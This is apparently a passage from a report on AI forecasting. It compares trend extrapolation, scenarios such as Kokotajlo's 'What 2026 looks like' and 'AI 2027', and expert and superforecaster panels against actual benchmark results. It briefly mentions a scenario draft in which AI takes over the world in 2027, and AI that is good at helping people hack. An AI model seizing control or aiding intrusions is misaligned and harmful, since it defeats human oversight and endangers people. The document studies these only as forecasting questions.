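Very little evidence supports the figure of 20%, though. One could count the two kinks Alexander identifies since 2010, or the six new paradigms on his longer list, which goes back to the 1950s and includes four from 2010 or later.

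| Basis for the yearly chance | Yearly chance | Chance within three years | Chance of mastering the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six paradigms in about 70 years | 9% | 24% | 13% |
| Two kinks in 16 years | 13% | 33% | 17% |
| Assumed above | 20% | 49% | 22% |
| Four paradigms in 16 years | 25% | 58% | 25% |

Both counts that begin in 2010 are probably too high, because they start in a year when one of the events they count happened. They're also very imprecise. If new factors arrive at random, two in 16 years gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 36% for the yearly chance of a new one. Over three years, that range becomes 4% to 74%, and the forecast for the task runs from 7% to 31%. The forecast depends just as much on the 40%, which rests on an expert's reasoning about how hard the task is rather than on a count of past events.

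## Scenarios and expert forecasts: how they have done

An estimate like the expert's 40% has to come from somebody's reasoning about what could happen. Forecasters organise this reasoning mainly by writing scenarios, which are detailed stories about how the future might unfold, or by pooling estimates from a panel of people.

A scenario can include a factor that past data lack, because the writer has to decide what happens next and why. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, began *What 2026 looks like* (2021) with a history of 2022, then built each year on the one before until he reached 2026. He described his reasoning to Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Once a model predicts text well, developers can train it to write text, which gives them a chatbot. The chatbot can then write notes to itself to work towards a better answer. Later, several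 models can call on one another and check each other's work. Kokotajlo worked out these steps by asking what the existing technology made possible, but he took his model sizes from trends in Cotra's work.

All this detail makes a scenario very unlikely to come true as a whole. If a scenario contains 35 independent claims and each has a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about one in 260,000. It makes more sense to score the claims separately.

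A panel can help because its members may know about different factors. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed after the Second World War, experts answer a questionnaire and give their reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) mentions a worry that the push for consensus suppresses valuable information. Taking the median forecast can also suppress it. Suppose 70 of 100 forecasters overlook a new factor and give an event a 2% chance, while the other 30 allow for it and give 20%. The median is 2%, the same as if nobody had thought of the factor, while the mean is 7.4%.

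### Kokotajlo's predictions of new abilities

Kokotajlo published his scenario in August 2021, 15 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These are his main claims about new kinds of ability and their uses:

| Prediction, with its year in the scenario | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People pay to talk to fine-tuned chatbots (2022) | ChatGPT came out in November 2022, with a paid version in February 2023 | Hit |
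| Models write notes to themselves but easily lose the thread (2024) | o1 reasoned at length and did well in mathematics in September 2024 | Right method, too pessimistic |
| Developers care more about running models longer than about making them bigger (2025) | Reasoning models became a main source of progress | Hit |
| AI plays Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, as well as human experts (2025) | Meta's Cicero played at a high level in 2022 | Right ability, three years late |
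| Assistants do serious work after training on games (2026) | Agents became useful after training on mathematics, coding and web research | Right result, wrong cause |
| AI companions chat with users while playing video games with them (2026) | This didn't become an important product | Miss |
| AI propaganda splits the internet into political territories (2026) | No such split occurred | Miss |

The prediction about running models longer is the most impressive. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so the obvious trend in 2021 was towards bigger models. Extending that trend would not have suggested any change in how models answer questions. Kokotajlo predicted this change and got the year roughly right, though he told Collier he had been somewhat lucky with the dates.

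He was less successful at predicting how developers would train agents, which matters because the training tasks help determine which abilities a model gains. AI has made some of its largest gains in mathematics and ordinary programming, but the scenario doesn't mention mathematics, and it mentions ordinary programming only through a hoped-for assistant that builds personal websites. Someone who relied on the scenario would have expected capable assistants by 2026, but would have had no particular reason to expect a gold-medal result in mathematics.

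Kokotajlo's forecast about video games missed mostly for business reasons. He now thinks he should have considered how much it costs to process video and how little revenue it would bring in. AI systems are gaining the ability to play these games. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, and Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours the following month. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) treats these results as evidence against its author's prediction that no AI would play such a game as well as a typical ten-year-old in 2026.

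The error about propaganda may also have come more from misjudging people's choices than from misjudging what AI can do. Kokotajlo considers the techniques he described technically feasible, and he points out that people who run influence campaigns don't publish their results. He thinks he was probably wrong about the effects but is very uncertain how large they are.

Some other claims are too vague to score. Kokotajlo wrote that AI's contribution to chip design in 2024 would be small but growing, and that some apps that had failed the year before would start to work. It's hard to imagine what would have proved either claim wrong.

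Writing the story also led him to ask, for the first time, what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings if millions of people asked them. He predicted that companies would find it hard to keep chatbots flatly denying that they had any, which was partly right. A panel could have estimated the chance of this only after somebody had thought of the question.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer scored 35 of the claims about 2022 to 2024 in Kokotajlo's scenario. By his yearly counts, 19 were right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. He spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition. The three predictions that impressed him most were about revenue and the size of models and training runs, so his count is weak evidence of how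 well Kokotajlo foresaw new abilities.

### Authors who grade themselves

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), giving quantitative predictions a pace of 1 if progress was on schedule and 0.5 if it was half as fast.

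They put the overall pace at about 65% and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. The 65% is an average over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 were about compute, and the authors didn't want compute to dominate the result.

The authors expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also included a prediction about a new ability, that training AI to write code and browse the web would make it good at hacking. In February 2026, the authors judged that AI was already very good at helping people hack, but they weren't sure how well it could hack alone.

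A forecast's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which version is graded. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the forecasters' 2025 model. They had also published a graph that showed a faster path because of an error, and the horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown there.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90% in August 2026. The graders had dropped some older predictions by then, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, which may account for part of the improvement. They found the section on early 2026, about automated coding, very accurate, but called the section on mid-2026, in which China's government brings the country's AI projects together, more of a miss.

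The authors chose the predictions, the measures and the weights, and they have an interest in a good result, but they publish their spreadsheet and report their failures, which makes the grades easier to check. Using a single pace also assumes that the story is right except for its speed. If AI became excellent at coding but stayed poor at choosing research projects, no adjustment to the speed would fix the forecast.

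Graders have even more freedom with qualitative claims. In the scenario, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions in 2027. FutureSearch, which contributed forecasts to the project, compares this with the US government's decision to stop using Anthropic's models, a decision that a judge later blocked. The real event came earlier and affected a whole company instead of individuals, so graders could disagree about whether the scenario was right.

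### The MATH forecasts of 2021

Panels have a clearer record, because their organisers usually write down how they will settle each question. In 2021 Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks through Hypermind, a forecasting platform that offered prize money. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored 6.9%, and the median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025.

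Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, almost reaching the forecast for 2025 three years early. Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the results lay in the far right tail of the forecasters' predicted ranges. He and the experts he had talked to had also expected slower progress. According to a comment on *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the platform made it hard to enter wide ranges on some questions. The forecasters may therefore have been less confident than their answers suggest, but this doesn't explain why their median forecast was almost 38 points too low.

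A simple trend forecast from the same year did far worse. In the paper that introduced MATH, Dan Hendrycks, Steinhardt and colleagues extrapolated the relation between model size and score. They calculated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, more than 10^23 times as many as GPT-3, and argued that better methods were therefore necessary. The panel forecast 52% within four years, so it evidently expected better methods too, but it expected them to take much longer than they did.

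Minerva was a version of PaLM trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It wrote out its steps, and its final answer was the most common among many attempts. Even with one attempt per problem, it scored 33.6%, far above the forecast. The forecasts came a few months before Cobbe and colleagues' work on verifiers and Jason Wei's on chain-of-thought prompting, so most of the evidence for these methods did not exist yet.

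### A gold medal at odds of 2.3%

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a long tournament on risks to humanity. The participants included experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-range questions), who tried to persuade one another through written arguments. One question was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to the institute's later review of the tournament's accuracy, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The experts had also given higher odds than the superforecasters to the scores that models reached on MATH and two other benchmarks.

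Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, so a single surprise isn't strong evidence of bad forecasting. The misses on benchmarks add to the evidence, but they aren't independent of the olympiad miss, since faster progress in language models contributed to all of them. The participants overestimated progress in making cheap green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about every technology.

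A trend forecaster in 2022 would have had almost no olympiad scores to extrapolate from, but the panel could at least give odds for the event. An organisation that prepared for anything with a chance above 5% would have prepared for this event based on the experts' forecast, but not the superforecasters'.

### Panels that had seen reasoning models

The forecasters in a survey for 2025 had an advantage, because OpenAI had announced o1 and o3 by the time many of them answered. AI Digest, a website that explains AI, collected the answers of 421 people, most of them in the early years of a career in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives these results:

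| Benchmark | Score before the forecast, including o3 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the panel was off by an average of 10 points, whereas a forecast of no change would have been off by 30.

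Pimpale and colleagues' trend forecasts are a better comparison. They forecast 87% on SWE-bench, almost the same as the panel, but on RE-Bench the panel's forecast of 1.1 was much closer to the result than their 0.73. However, that result covers only five of RE-Bench's seven tasks, and their trend came mostly from models older than o1. The panel's advantage may therefore have come from newer information rather than better reasoning about causes.

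Causal reasoning seems to have made the panel's forecast for Cybench worse. Some respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because they would attract scrutiny. Others looked at how hard the tasks were and ignored the existing trend. Both lines of reasoning led to forecasts that were too low.

The panel also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. A model could meet the standard for a high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create an existing one. Many forecasters argued that the first was too difficult and underestimated the second, even though the question described it.

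Forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Asking about the same milestone in different ways can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI better than a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In another 2026 report, on the future of AI research, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating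 progress.

That makes the panel's near-term forecasts look too low, but it doesn't prove that 2050 is too late. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are a poor measure of progress towards AGI. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the year's results about as well as people who expected it sooner.

### Remembered forecasts and listed tasks

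The success of one scenario doesn't show how well scenarios work in general. Suppose 100 people had written equally detailed stories in 2021, and each had a 2% chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo's by luck. There would be an 87% chance that at least one did, and people would mostly remember that one. Nobody knows how many comparable stories there were. Kokotajlo challenged his critics to produce an equally detailed story they had written in 2021 that was more accurate. That is a fair test of the critics, but it doesn't measure how reliable scenarios are as a forecasting method.

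A forecaster's reputation also tends to be simpler than the record. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, sums up Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario with "He got it all right" before listing exceptions. The published scenario leaves out Kokotajlo's most dramatic predictions from 2021. He later explained that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over the world that year. He stopped before that point partly because it was hard to write, so the published story covers the years that were easiest to get right.

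The same problem affects other well-known forecasts. A 2026 scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* still lists its largest claims as pending, including an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029. *AI 2027* is a better test than most because it was famous before anyone knew how its predictions would turn out. According to its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project also offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, which later graders could compare with *AI 2027*.

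Panels have a different selection problem, because organisers can ask only about tasks that somebody has listed. They also tend to choose tests on which models have already begun to score. This was true of all five benchmarks in the survey for 2025, so the good results there are weak evidence of how well panels can predict abilities that start from nothing. Even *AI 2027* made no predictions for most of the benchmarks its authors now consider important, because those tests didn't exist at the time.

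### What structured monitoring could add

The National Research Council suggests repeating Delphi surveys of expert panels at regular intervals, or whenever the underlying data change. It also recommends combining methods, for instance by comparing an extrapolation with expert judgement. If the two disagree, forecasters can look for a factor that one of them omits.

Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI changes quickly in the late 2020s. They recommend following several indicators in real time and trying to detect breaks in trends as well as extending them. Checking whether several indicators agree reduces false alarms. The method for detecting acceleration in the ECI gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations that had no acceleration. If three independent indicators each had that false-alarm rate, all three would give false alarms at once about 5% of the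 time. Real indicators often share benchmarks or models, so the benefit would be smaller.

They also want decision-makers to choose in advance which observations would make them reconsider their plans. One example is an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% for the work that Claude led in August 2026 doesn't measure the second directly. Such a trigger needs a definition that outsiders can check, and the companies that hold the data may not want to share it.

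Scenarios could help forecasters choose which indicators to monitor. Three years before OpenAI announced o1, Kokotajlo's story gave them a reason to measure how much models improve when they run for longer. A factor that no scenario includes would have no indicator of its own, and forecasters would have to notice it through its effect on broader measures such as the ECI.
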